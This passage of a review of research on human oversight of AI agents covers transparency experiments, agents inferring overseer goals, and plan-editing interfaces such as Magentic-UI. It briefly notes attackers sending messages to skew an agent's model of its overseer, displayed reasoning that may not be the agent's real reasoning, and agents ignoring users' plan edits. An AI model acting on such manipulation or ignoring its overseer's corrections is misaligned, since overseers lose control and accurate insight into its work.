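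The third group did worse even though it had everything the second group had, which suggests that people cannot simply ignore information they do not need. Wright and colleagues had predicted a decline because they thought too much information would overwhelm people. They also point to ambiguity, which seems the likelier cause, since the addition was only a few words long and workload did not rise. The age of a report is hard to use. Fog reported an hour ago may have lifted or thickened, and RoboLeader did not indicate which. Someone who cannot work out what the age implies may assume that the agent has taken it into account and defer to it. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it changed the amount and the clarity of the information together.

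The result is more troubling because the third group trusted RoboLeader significantly more than the second group did, reported less frustration and time pressure, and answered more questions correctly about what was around the convoy. Their display was better by most of the measures a developer might collect in a user trial. The group that wrongly accepted the fewest suggestions had the lowest average trust, which is reasonable when an agent is wrong a third of the time, and gave the display the lowest usability scores.

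In the first experiment, participants knew only that the detour was supposed to be at least as safe as the original road. In Wright and colleagues' second experiment, the map showed hazards on both routes. The agent's reasons then had little effect on overreliance, perhaps because people could see for themselves why a detour was good or bad. The age of the report still appeared to make things worse.

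Showing reasons also made differences between people matter more. Before the second experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, which measures how prone someone is to complacency. When the screen showed no reasons, high and low scorers wrongly accepted similar numbers of recommendations. When it showed reasons, the people prone to complacency did worse than the others. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, the reasons seemed to hurt that group more than they helped anyone. An explanation can prompt some people to check a recommendation but reassure others that they don't need to.

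In two other experiments by Wright's group, which Bhaskara reviews, participants chose routes for a simulated team of soldiers and, in the second experiment, for a robot that travelled with it. They used less fuel when the display explained the cost of each route. When it also forecast how each choice would affect the resources left for the whole mission, they used more fuel than with the explanation alone. Forecasts had helped people understand the robotic mule, however, so their value seems to depend on the decision and on how easily the person can apply the forecast to it.

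### Accepting more good advice without refusing more bad advice

In more recent experiments, each person has made many more decisions, which gives a clearer picture of the two kinds of error. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions in which they chose between two unmanned vehicles. A simulated decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. The students had 25 seconds to decide and learned after every mission whether they and the aid had been right.

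The task was a small calculation in which each vehicle had weighted scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover it. Rain and other conditions along the route raised or lowered the scores. For half of the missions, the students saw only how much weight the aid gave to each measure. For the other half, they also saw which vehicle the aid rated better on each measure, and bar graphs of its calculations with symbols for the conditions it had included. The students could therefore see the aid's mistakes. For example, if it had left out rain on the route, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the graph.

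Fuller disclosure made the students much better at accepting right recommendations. They also made correct decisions faster, rated their workload lower and trusted the aid more. But they became no better at refusing wrong recommendations. Their sensitivity rose only because they accepted more of the right ones, and their bias shifted towards agreement. By contrast, Mercado and colleagues found the largest gain in refusing bad plans.

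The students could have found the errors by comparing the graph with the map, but that takes effort, and a neat graph with a green border around the winning vehicle makes it tempting to skip the comparison. On three missions out of four, skipping it did no harm. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites two other experiments that also found more agreement. It also cites a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues with a worse result, in which fuller disclosure reduced both correct rejections and sensitivity. An overseer with much to lose from a wrong choice might check more carefully. Other research has linked people's reliance on automation to the risk in a decision as well as to trust, and these students risked at most part of a 30 Australian dollar bonus.

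Half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They knew these meant 90% and 60%. This information did not improve their decisions overall. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they refused more of its bad advice, but also refused more of its good advice and took longer over it. Their ability to tell good advice from bad did not change. Confidence ratings and explanations did not reinforce each other either, although one might have expected students to check the graph for the error when confidence was low.

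This is partly because advice that is right 60% of the time is still better than the alternative, so someone who does no checking should follow it at both levels of confidence. Pilots did benefit from confidence ratings in a 2006 experiment on ice forming on aircraft. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could improve their results by always rejecting it, and some reported doing so. A confidence rating is most useful when it is low enough to reverse the decision, or when it prompts the person to check evidence that can show whether the advice is wrong.

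The difference from IMPACT may arise because its display identified a specific doubt, such as the effect of fog on speed, which a participant could compare with the rest of the mission. A general statement that the aid is somewhat confident gives them nothing specific to check. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment here has directly compared the two kinds of uncertainty information on the same task.

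### Navigators and plant operators

Professionals may use explanations differently from students who have just learned a task. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested 34 ship navigators with an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The navigators interpreted the system's displays in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The displays had four levels of disclosure, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned manoeuvres, reasoning and input data.

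More disclosure by the system improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload, and it was especially useful in heavy traffic. Complex situations generally made the system harder to understand, but the navigators still understood its reasoning when it disclosed enough. However, when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what it had decided and what it planned to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore warn developers to take care with disclosure in time-critical tasks.

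This is better evidence for professional use than the student experiments provide, partly because the researchers observed and interviewed navigators to find out what information they needed, and developed the interface with five of them. But the participants' task in the experiment was to interpret what the system was doing. Navigators need to understand the system's actions to stop a bad manoeuvre, but the results do not show how often a navigator with a fuller display would stop one.

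*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments in plant operation. In the first two, disclosure improved human performance with automation of individual components. The benefit did not reappear in the third, where automation took control of the plant to carry out whole procedures and a dedicated display represented it as an agent. The paper advises caution in applying results from component automation to agents.

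That caution is relevant to the database migration, because showing the status of one automatic copy is simpler than showing what an agent is doing when it decides the order of the tables, takes them offline and responds to failures. The overseer has to relate each of the agent's steps to a plan that may change. A display that works for the single copy could therefore fail for the whole migration, even if it were equally accurate.

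### Why the reviews disagree

A systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) of 17 experiments found that situation awareness and performance generally tended to improve with agent transparency, without added workload, particularly when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its work. Results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the designers had built the information into the main display. The review and the navigator study are both part of van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

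In *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) combined results across studies into an average effect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* includes this meta-analysis among the syntheses that link greater disclosure to more accurate use of automation, without longer decision times or higher perceived workload.

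Rajabiyazdi and her colleagues reach a more reserved conclusion in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. They thought the existing narrative reviews were inadequate and ran several statistical analyses of their own. One combined ten studies of task performance, from which they could not conclude that disclosure improves performance on average across comparable studies. The data were consistent with either a real average benefit or none.

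A set of mostly encouraging experiments can produce this result if they differ enough from one another. Take ten studies with invented effects, measured in standard deviations of performance. Disclosure improves performance by 0.8 in five of them and reduces it by 0.2 in the other five. The average is a gain of 0.3. If the ten are a sample of all the studies that researchers might have run, the 95% confidence interval for the wider average is

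0.3 ± 2.26 × 0.53 / √10 ≈ −0.08 to 0.68

Here 0.53 is the standard deviation of the ten effects, and 2.26 is the multiplier for a sample of ten. The interval includes zero, so the analyst cannot rule out that disclosure makes no difference on average. The uncertainty comes from differences between the studies, so it would remain even if every study measured its own effect perfectly, and adding participants to the same ten studies would not narrow the interval. The average would also be a poor guide for a designer, since none of the ten displays had an effect of 0.3.

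The result can also depend on the measure used. The 2024 experiment with undergraduates found that participants accepted more good advice, but it found no detectable improvement in how often they refused bad advice. Boyce and colleagues found no gain in awareness, but their experiment provides little evidence about decisions because the participants made none for the robot. Reviews that group awareness, speed and accuracy under "performance" may therefore be combining effects that differ in direction.

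An analyst also has to decide which displays to compare. In RoboLeader's first experiment, wrong acceptances differed by about 1.1 standard deviations between no reason and a reason (calculated from the published averages), which is one of the strongest results in the field. Between no reason and the fullest message, the difference was about 0.26, which is small and indistinguishable from chance. Both estimates come from the same 60 people, and either could fairly be reported as the effect of "more disclosure".

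## How agents learn what their overseers want and think

In most of the experiments on agent disclosure, the agent could learn little from the overseer except whether she accepted its proposal. An overseer can also state her goals, change a constraint, answer questions and explain her corrections. The agent can infer what she wants or thinks from things she does for other reasons, such as opening a file or looking at part of the screen. Recent evidence on what people state outright comes largely from studies of language-model agents that write software, in which a second language model usually plays the human.

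### Goals and constraints

In her first instruction to the migration agent, the engineer says what result she wants but forgets to mention some requirements. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Users added some of these requirements later, and the agent could have worked out 52% of the useful additions from the project itself.

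Sometimes the user doesn't know the requirement either. In one of their examples, a shop's checkout keeps timing out, so the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the code, the records or its own test runs. The opening instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models succeeded at the first attempt on 61% to 83% of the tasks when they received all five requirements in writing, and on 3% to 28% when they received the partial instruction. When told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first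 attempt than when told to follow it literally.

An overseer can also add a constraint after work has begun. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated user starts with incomplete instructions, then reveals the rest in stages while criticising the agent's work. The strongest models completed roughly half as many tasks this way as when they had all the requirements from the start. Failure to obtain information was rarely the only problem, as the agents also introduced bugs and forgot earlier requirements as feedback accumulated. An engineer who mentions in the morning that billing must stay online therefore can't assume that the agent will still take this into account in the afternoon.

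Removing a constraint raises a different problem because the agent has to judge how far the permission extends. If the engineer says "you can take orders offline now", she may mean for the next ten minutes or for the rest of the migration. The agent may have to ask again if it assumes the shorter period, but it may cause an outage if it assumes the longer one.

### Answers to the agent's questions

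An agent that notices a gap can ask about it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, measured how much this helps with 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent could question a simulated client for as many rounds as it liked, and then had to build the software without further help. They compared this with two other conditions for two of the models. The figures are the percentage of tasks on which the finished software passed every test:

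| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between the incomplete request and the complete requirements for the first model, and about half of it for the second. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

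An agent can also misunderstand an answer. Li and colleagues quizzed the agents separately on what the client wanted, including requirements that the request had left out but the client had then fully explained. Depending on the model, the agents got about 2.8% to 6.4% of these requirements wrong. Each task had about five requirements, so if an agent had an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding each one, it would misunderstand at least one requirement in about 23% of tasks (1 − 0.95⁵).

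These were favourable conditions for asking questions. The simulated client knew all the requirements and did not tire of answering, and another model checked each reply before the agent saw it. The researchers had also told the agents to ask. Without that instruction, agents may not realise that they need to. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that language models struggled to distinguish incomplete instructions from complete ones, although asking about the incomplete ones improved performance by up to 74%. An agent also has to judge whether a question is worth the interruption.

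### A reason with a correction

Suppose the migration agent proposes to take the orders table offline at 23:50, and the engineer replies, "Don't do that." The agent still doesn't know what to do instead. Perhaps the orders table must never go offline, or no table may go offline at night, or the engineer wants to finish something first. If the agent guesses wrong, it may leave the table out of the migration, or wait ten minutes and try again at a worse time.

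Now suppose she says, "Don't do that, because billing runs at midnight." The agent can look up which tables the billing run reads, find that addresses is another, and keep both online. It can move them at two in the morning, when the run has finished. It can also avoid copying other large tables at midnight, since that might slow the run even if every table stays online. And it can check the schedule and, if tonight's run has moved to three o'clock, tell her before it takes anything offline at two.

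The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some support for this. When an agent's work failed, the simulated user described a consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, but not the rule the agent had broken. The leading models fixed 45% of the reported problems on the next attempt and another 15% on the one after, leaving 40% unfixed. In 84% of the unfixed cases, the same model had met the requirement when it was given the rule in writing from the start. In the most common failure, the agent repaired the particular problem the user reported but still broke the rule.

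This was not a direct test of giving reasons, because the models that had the rule also had all the other requirements, and had them before starting work. A fairer test would give two agents the same correction at the same moment but include a reason for only one of them.

A reason can also be wrong. The engineer may be sure that billing runs at midnight because it did last year. In 10 of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues studied, the main failure was that the agent acted on the user's mistaken belief even though the project's records contradicted it.

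### Goals inferred from actions

The engineer does many things without explaining them, and the agent can use them as evidence of her goal. It needs an estimate of how likely each goal was beforehand, P(goal), and of how likely she would be to act as she did if she had that goal, P(action | goal). Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent calculates the right-hand side for each goal and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to 1.

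Suppose the engineer opens the billing table during the afternoon. She may be inspecting the agent's work or answering a customer's query, and the agent initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5. It estimates that she would open this table with probability 0.8 if she were inspecting the work and 0.2 if she were answering a query. Then

inspecting: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

answering: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

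The total is 0.5, so the probability that she is inspecting the work is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The agent might reasonably delay its next step until she has finished.

But suppose the agent is wrong about how she answers queries. Most customers ask about payments, so she would open the billing table with probability 0.8 whether she was answering a query or inspecting the agent's work. Opening it is then no evidence of her goal, but the agent still multiplies the odds by four each time she does it. After three times, it reaches odds of 64 to 1, or 98%, that she is inspecting its work. The correct probability remains 50% however many times she opens the table, so further observation makes the agent more confident but no more accurate.

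The agent will also go wrong if her real goal isn't on its list. If she opened the table to delete a test record, the agent will still divide all the probability between inspecting and answering.

### Models of a person's computer use

Language models can propose goals that no programmer listed in advance. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a person's emails or screenshots and writes statements about her, each with a confidence score. For example, after reading a wedding invitation on her screen, the system might state with high confidence that she has been invited to a wedding, and with less confidence that she needs to rent a suit.

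In the first trial, the system analyzed the last 200 emails of 18 people, who judged 76% of the sampled statements about themselves to be accurate, including all those with the highest confidence score. In a second trial, the system watched five people's screens over five days, and they judged 79% of its statements to be accurate.

Shaikh and colleagues used the Brier score to check whether the confidence scores were also reasonable. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where 1 is true and 0 is false, so lower scores are better. For a statement made with confidence 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false. The system scored 0.17 on emails and 0.28 on screens. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, so by this measure the system's confidence scores in the screen trial were no better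 than that. The system's errors were mostly underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence if the agent responds by asking.

One participant found that the system had based statements about their interests on a phishing email. This is the same error as the billing-table one, because people receive phishing emails whatever their interests are. An attacker could exploit it by sending messages designed to change an agent's estimate of what its overseer wants.

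### Showing the inference to the overseer

An agent can't always learn what someone wants by observing them for longer. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person researching a city she has never visited. She may want a stable home for a growing family, or she may want to leave a community where she no longer belongs. If her spreadsheets and searches are equally likely under both goals, then by Bayes' rule they don't change the probability of either, however many screenshots the agent collects.

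Their system therefore shows people the goals it has inferred, lets them edit the wording and uses their corrections in later inferences. In a week-long trial, 14 people rated the accuracy of the goals at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3, and gave 80% of them a rating of at least 1. These were long-term life goals, which are probably harder to infer than what an engineer wants from a database. But each person had helped the system by describing their roles, routines and sources of stress beforehand.

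The migration agent could do something similar by showing the message "You seem to be inspecting my work, so I have paused." Suppose the engineer would reject this 5% of the time if it were true and 95% of the time if it were false. The agent starts from its mistaken 0.8, and she says no:

inspecting: 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

answering: 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19

The probability that she is inspecting its work falls to 0.04 / 0.23, or about 0.17. Her one-word answer corrects an error that more observation would have made worse.

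*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested whether people work better with an agent when they can see what it thinks they want. Participants in an online game played a worker who had to walk to one of four stations. A simple software agent, the fetcher, had to bring the right tool to the same station without being told which one. The score depended on how many steps passed before the two met, so participants did best by taking a short route that also made their destination obvious.

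Whenever the worker moved away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. It headed for a station once that station's probability passed 0.95. For example, if two stations remained at 0.5 each, one step away from the second would leave 0.5 and 0.025, which rescale to about 0.952 and 0.048. The fetcher would then set off for the first. No probability reached zero, so the fetcher could recover if the worker had taken a detour.

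Amitai and colleagues recruited 313 people and analysed the results of 279. One group saw nothing of the fetcher's beliefs, a second always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, and a third could click a button to see this information. Everyone played each of four increasingly difficult layouts three times.

The three groups did not differ significantly in the number of steps (p = 0.97) or the time they took (p = 0.93). They also gave similar ratings for satisfaction (p = 0.11) and workload (p = 0.24). In the third group, people who clicked the button more often were neither more satisfied nor more successful.

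The evidence that people thought the collaboration was better comes from their written answers. Of those who never saw the fetcher's beliefs, 36% said its behaviour confused them. Of those who always saw its beliefs, 49% described trying to influence it, for instance by steering it towards a particular toolbox. In the group with the button, 40% said they understood its logic in ambiguous situations, but 45% still complained that it was inefficient or unresponsive. ChatGPT sorted the answers into themes and the first author checked them, so this is weaker evidence than a difference in the ratings would have been.

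Amitai and colleagues suggest that the display may have overloaded people for moments too brief to show up in an overall workload rating. It may also have given them little useful information. They could already watch the fetcher move, and they could correct its belief only by walking differently. An engineer who can reply "no, I'm answering a customer" can correct the agent much more directly, but the experiment did not test this kind of correction.

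### A language model as kitchen partner

In psychology, *theory of mind* is the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. It is mutual when two partners each do this about the other. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied it with an agent that ran on the language model GPT-4o mini. Each participant and the agent prepared burgers together against the clock in a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. The researchers recruited 80 people through a university and kept the data from 68.

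At regular intervals, the agent wrote itself a short note about the human's habits and plans, such as a preference for the most urgent orders, and adjusted its own work accordingly. Participants played three games with this ability switched on and three with it switched off. They knew that there were two agents but not how they differed. They were also divided into four groups according to who could send messages. The agent could write up to ten words at a time, and the human could click on ready-made messages such as a request for an ingredient. The average best scores were:

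| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Human only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The agent's theory of mind made no significant difference to the score, but it made people feel better understood, by about a third of a standard deviation. In an earlier check with a rule-based partner, the agent averaged 136 points with theory of mind and 115.5 without it. But it played only ten games in each condition, and the scores varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

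The teams in which both sides could send messages scored lowest, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the burden of communicating during a fast game. But nearly all the participants who could send messages sent fewer than one per game on average. They had to control their chef with the keyboard and send messages with the mouse while orders were running out of time. The agent therefore had very few messages from people to learn from, and the experiment can't show how useful more would have been. An engineer overseeing an afternoon-long migration would have more time to write messages than these players did.

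### Gaze and physiological signals

An agent can use a camera that tracks the engineer's eyes to find out which parts of the screen she has looked at. This is more useful for finding out what she has missed than what she has understood. If she has never looked at the line about billing, she almost certainly hasn't read it, and the agent can show it again. Even if she looked at it for three seconds, she may have been thinking about something else. The measurements may also be unavailable for some people, as they were in the first RoboLeader experiment.

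Physiological signals, such as heart rate, can indicate strain. Rauffet's (2021) thesis on how machines can adapt to their operators, *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes estimating an operator's mental workload from physiological and behavioural data. The system can then adjust the help it gives. One test case was a simulated surveillance job.

Combining the two kinds of data helps because a physiological signal can have many causes. The engineer's heart may be beating faster because the migration worries her or because she has just run up the stairs. If she has also started making typing errors and left two messages unanswered, overload becomes more likely. Even then, the agent doesn't know which task is straining her or what she would like to give up. It can safely postpone a question that isn't urgent, but taking over one of her tasks is riskier because she may have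 had a good reason to watch it.

### Privacy, unstated reasons and changing preferences

Software that watches everything on the engineer's screen saves her from having to explain herself, but it also sees her private messages. In the five-person trial by Shaikh and colleagues, the system correctly concluded that one participant was unhappy with their job, which few people would want their employer to know. The same participant told the researchers, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Others got used to the system and sometimes forgot it was running, so their consent at the start did not mean they stayed aware of it.

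Shaikh and colleagues recommend that such models run on the user's own computer or private servers. They also added a filter to discard anything the person would not expect the system to keep. In the email study, participants still flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. One participant was surprised that the system named their friends, who had not agreed to take part. In the screen trial, the filter let through sensitive topics because a participant had already discussed them with other people.

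These safeguards work best when the person being watched controls the system. An employee may not be able to refuse software that her employer installs, or delete what it has inferred about her. Collecting less data would protect her better. The migration agent needs the engineer's availability and the requirement that billing stay online. She can provide both without letting it see her screen.

People can't always explain what they want. An experienced engineer may reject a plan because it looks wrong to her, and only later work out why. The agent can look for the reason in the project, but current models are not very good at this. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the leading models made a first attempt and then met at most 18% of the remaining unstated requirements before the user reported a problem. The agent can also suggest a reason. "Is it because of the midnight billing run?"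 is easier for the engineer to answer than "Why?", although she might agree to a plausible reason that isn't hers.

Her preferences may also change during the work, so an accurate record of what she wanted this morning can mislead the agent. If she states her reason, the agent has some protection, because it can tell when the reason stops applying. For example, once the billing run is over, the agent no longer has to keep the orders table online for it. Shaikh and colleagues had their system estimate how quickly each statement would go out of date, so that "is debugging a memory leak" would expire sooner than "is a PhD student".

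An agent that uses Bayes' rule can allow for changes in a person's goal by assuming that the goal sometimes switches between observations. Suppose an engineer is inspecting the agent's work, and the agent is 98% sure of this (odds of 64 to 1). She then turns to customer queries and does something that is four times as likely if she is answering a query as if she is inspecting. If the agent assumes that her goal never changes, the odds fall only to 16 to 1, and it is still 94% sure that she is inspecting. If it allows a 10% chance of a switch before each observation, its confidence falls to 66%. However, such an agent can never be very sure of her goal, even when she keeps to it, so it will have to ask her more often.

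## Interfaces for reviewing and steering agents while they work

For the engineer to tell an agent that billing must stay online, its interface must give her somewhere to say so. Her message helps only if the software lets it affect what the agent does next. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft that combines many such controls. The prototype runs on a language model and can browse the web, run code and handle files. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, draws up a plan and assigns each step either to a specialised agent, such as one that operates a web browser, or to the user.

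### One task from plan to confirmation

Suppose the engineer gives the database migration to an agent with these controls. The Orchestrator first checks whether the request is clear. If she hasn't named the new server, for example, it asks her which one to use. It then shows a plan as a list of steps in plain English, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The plan might be to back up the tables, copy them from smallest to largest, taking each offline while it is copied, compare the row counts, and delete the originals.

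Nothing runs until she accepts the plan. She can first edit the steps herself, type a message asking for changes, or have the Orchestrator start again. She adds that billing must stay online and that the originals must be kept for a week. The Orchestrator works her edits into an updated plan and shows it to her again. This second review helps because an edit can break a later step. If customers keep paying while the agent copies the billing table, the old table will gain rows that the copy lacks, and the row counts won't match. If the updated plan still compares the counts as before, she can see that the agent added her instruction without adjusting the check it affects.

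Mozannar and colleagues chose plain language so that the user and the agent could share one version of the plan. A plan written as a program would be more flexible, but many users couldn't read it. Plain language is easier to edit but also easier to misread. In a server migration, for example, "leave billing online" could mean copying the billing table while it stays in use or leaving it on the old server permanently.

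Once the user accepts the plan, a progress bar counts the completed steps. Each step has a banner that she can open to see the agent's individual actions, and a live view of the browser shows where the agent is about to click. The Orchestrator keeps a *progress ledger*, in which it repeatedly records whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs changing, and which agent should do what next. If the plan needs changing, the Orchestrator returns to planning and asks for her approval again.

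The banner closes when its step is complete, which keeps the screen readable but also hides finished work, including any work that went wrong. The garbled dates in the orders table would be hidden behind a closed banner, and the step would appear to have succeeded.

At 15:50, the engineer notices that the agent is about to take the invoices table offline. She had forgotten that the payment page also reads that table. She can pause the agent and send it a message, change the remaining steps, or take over the browser. If she takes over, the interface reminds her to tell the agent about anything she changes, such as moving a table, because otherwise the agent would be working from outdated information about the database.

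Suppose a user pauses an agent and writes, "Keep invoices online too." If the agent replies with a revised plan that keeps invoices online "until 18:00", she can see that it mistook a lasting constraint for a temporary one, which a reply of "Understood" would not have shown her. The revised plan is most useful if the interface marks what has changed, because otherwise she has to compare two long lists.

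The agent may not follow a revised plan, even if the revision is correct. Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people using Magentic-UI for an hour each. Ten changed the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. Some were disappointed when the agent ignored their changes, and one said that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Three asked for changes to the plan to be easier to see. The engineer therefore has to check both that the new plan matches her instruction and that the agent's next actions match the new plan.

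### Whether people improve the plans they edit

An overseer can also make a good plan worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited through an online platform, who used a simulated assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than those in current agents. Three of its initial plans were correct and three were flawed.

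He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups. Two groups could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan, while the other two had to accept it unchanged. In each pair, one group could check every action as the assistant carried out the plan, and correct it in writing or specify a different action.

| | No involvement | Checks actions | Edits plan | Edits plan and checks actions |
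|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, and the four groups did not differ significantly in how often they got a correct result. The effects were larger on particular tasks. The initial plan for the alarm task was perfect, so editing could not improve it. With editing, the success rate on this task fell from 95% to 75% when the assistant ran unchecked, and from 89% to 82% when people checked its actions.

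In the currency task, the plan put two exchanges into one step. The assistant could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of the exchanges unless somebody split the step. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% succeeded with editing. The plan for the Japan trip was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. A plan editor would not have prevented this error, which arose after planning. Checking the assistant's actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could.

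The results for trust are more worrying. A participant's trust counted as calibrated if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. There were three of each, so someone who trusted all six would score 50%. The groups that couldn't edit scored 50% and 51%, and between 90% and 97% of the people in them trusted the assistant's flawed plan for booking a television repair. Editing didn't improve calibration, although He and colleagues had expected it to make people more critical, as debugging does.

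The participants were working on tasks that weren't their own, for a bonus of five pence per good plan or correct result. They had no private knowledge like the engineer's knowledge of billing, so the experiment didn't test one of the best reasons to let an overseer edit a plan. The success rates are also a poor guide to how current agents would perform. With a better model, fewer plans would need repair, and careless editing could do relatively more harm. People's readiness to trust a plausible plan may be a more lasting problem, since a better model's mistakes may look even more plausible.

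The participants who could check actions specified a replacement action 445 times and gave written feedback 254 times. Specifying the action fixes the immediate problem quickly, but it doesn't give the agent an explanation it can learn from.

### Changing the plan after seeing results

Overseers often discover what they want only after seeing some of the work. Four of the people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface that allows this, with an agent inside a document editor for scientific researchers. The agent's plans work somewhat like computational notebooks, in which a programmer runs a piece of code, looks at the result and revises the code before going on.

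A researcher highlights a question in her notes, and the agent proposes several plans for answering it. She picks one and can assign each step to the agent or to herself. For example, she might choose the first few papers, have the agent find similar ones, and then read them herself for common themes. A symbol beside each step shows whether it is waiting, running or finished, or needs her input. The agent stops when it reaches one of her steps. She can also delete irrelevant papers from a search result, and the agent uses the corrected list in later steps.

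If a user's edit makes the rest of the plan incoherent, the system replaces the later steps. For example, if she changes a step to list leading authors instead of papers, a following step that looks for similar papers no longer makes sense, so the agent writes a new one. This saves her from repairing the whole plan, but it also removes the old steps, which some participants wanted to keep for reference.

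A user can let the agent run through the whole plan or make it stop after each step. Stopping prevents an early mistake from affecting later steps. Running continuously lets the user read one result while the agent works on the next, and one participant preferred this because they could still go back and change things.

Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat window attached to the same agent. Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers used each for about 25 minutes on open questions from their own projects. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed in Cocoa and reassigned 15. Their median rating for how easily they could steer the agent was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat. Ease of use did not differ significantly.

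The researchers also spent less time reading with Cocoa. They spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output and 15% editing it or doing their own steps, whereas with chat they spent 54% reading and 3% asking the agent to change its output. The extra control made them more active, but it didn't make the results noticeably more useful to them, at least in 25 minutes. They gave both systems a median usefulness rating of 3.5. The comparison also doesn't show which feature helped, because the chat window had no editable plan. Feng and colleagues suggest that comparing Cocoa with a version whose plan users could edit only at the start would be more revealing.

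In the laboratory, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly to see what it could do. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research and kept more of the work for themselves, including close reading, writing and decisions about the central idea. Seven volunteers are too few to show how researchers generally divide their work with an agent. But a designer who saw only the laboratory sessions might have removed the option to keep a step, which the people who used Cocoa for longer would have missed.

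### Following several tasks at once

Few people want to watch an agent constantly. In the Magentic-UI study, the 12 participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes into a file, and working out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. One said that constantly watching the agent "defeats the whole purpose" of having it.

A red dot showed participants when a task needed their attention. Most found it clear, though two found it confusing. Coming back to a task was harder. Some participants caught up easily by reading the agent's summary and opening its reasoning if they felt lost. Others struggled to work out what it had done while they were away, and two suggested adding a short overview of the current state of every task.

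The main attraction of expandable reasoning is that an overseer can read one line while things go well and open the rest when something looks wrong. However, she may never open it if the summary looks right. Three participants found the reasoning text too long, and five complained that the plans were wordy or put several ideas into one step. Several wanted more pictures, such as a flow diagram or screenshots with the relevant parts marked. Separately, the displayed reasoning may not be the agent's real reasoning.

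Participants differed greatly in how carefully they checked the results. One went through the code and every screenshot, while another glanced at the answers as they appeared. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided five was enough. Another saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website, which "kinda defeats the point", but trusted it anyway. The interface had made both problems visible. Accepting a missing recipe is sensible, but accepting incomplete results in a database migration would be harmful.

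The participants gave the system an average of 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. While 75% agreed that it was easy to use, only 42% thought they would like to use it frequently. Eight complained about delays, which are a particular problem for mid-task steering because an instruction that arrives after the agent has acted is too late to prevent the action.

### Questions from the agent

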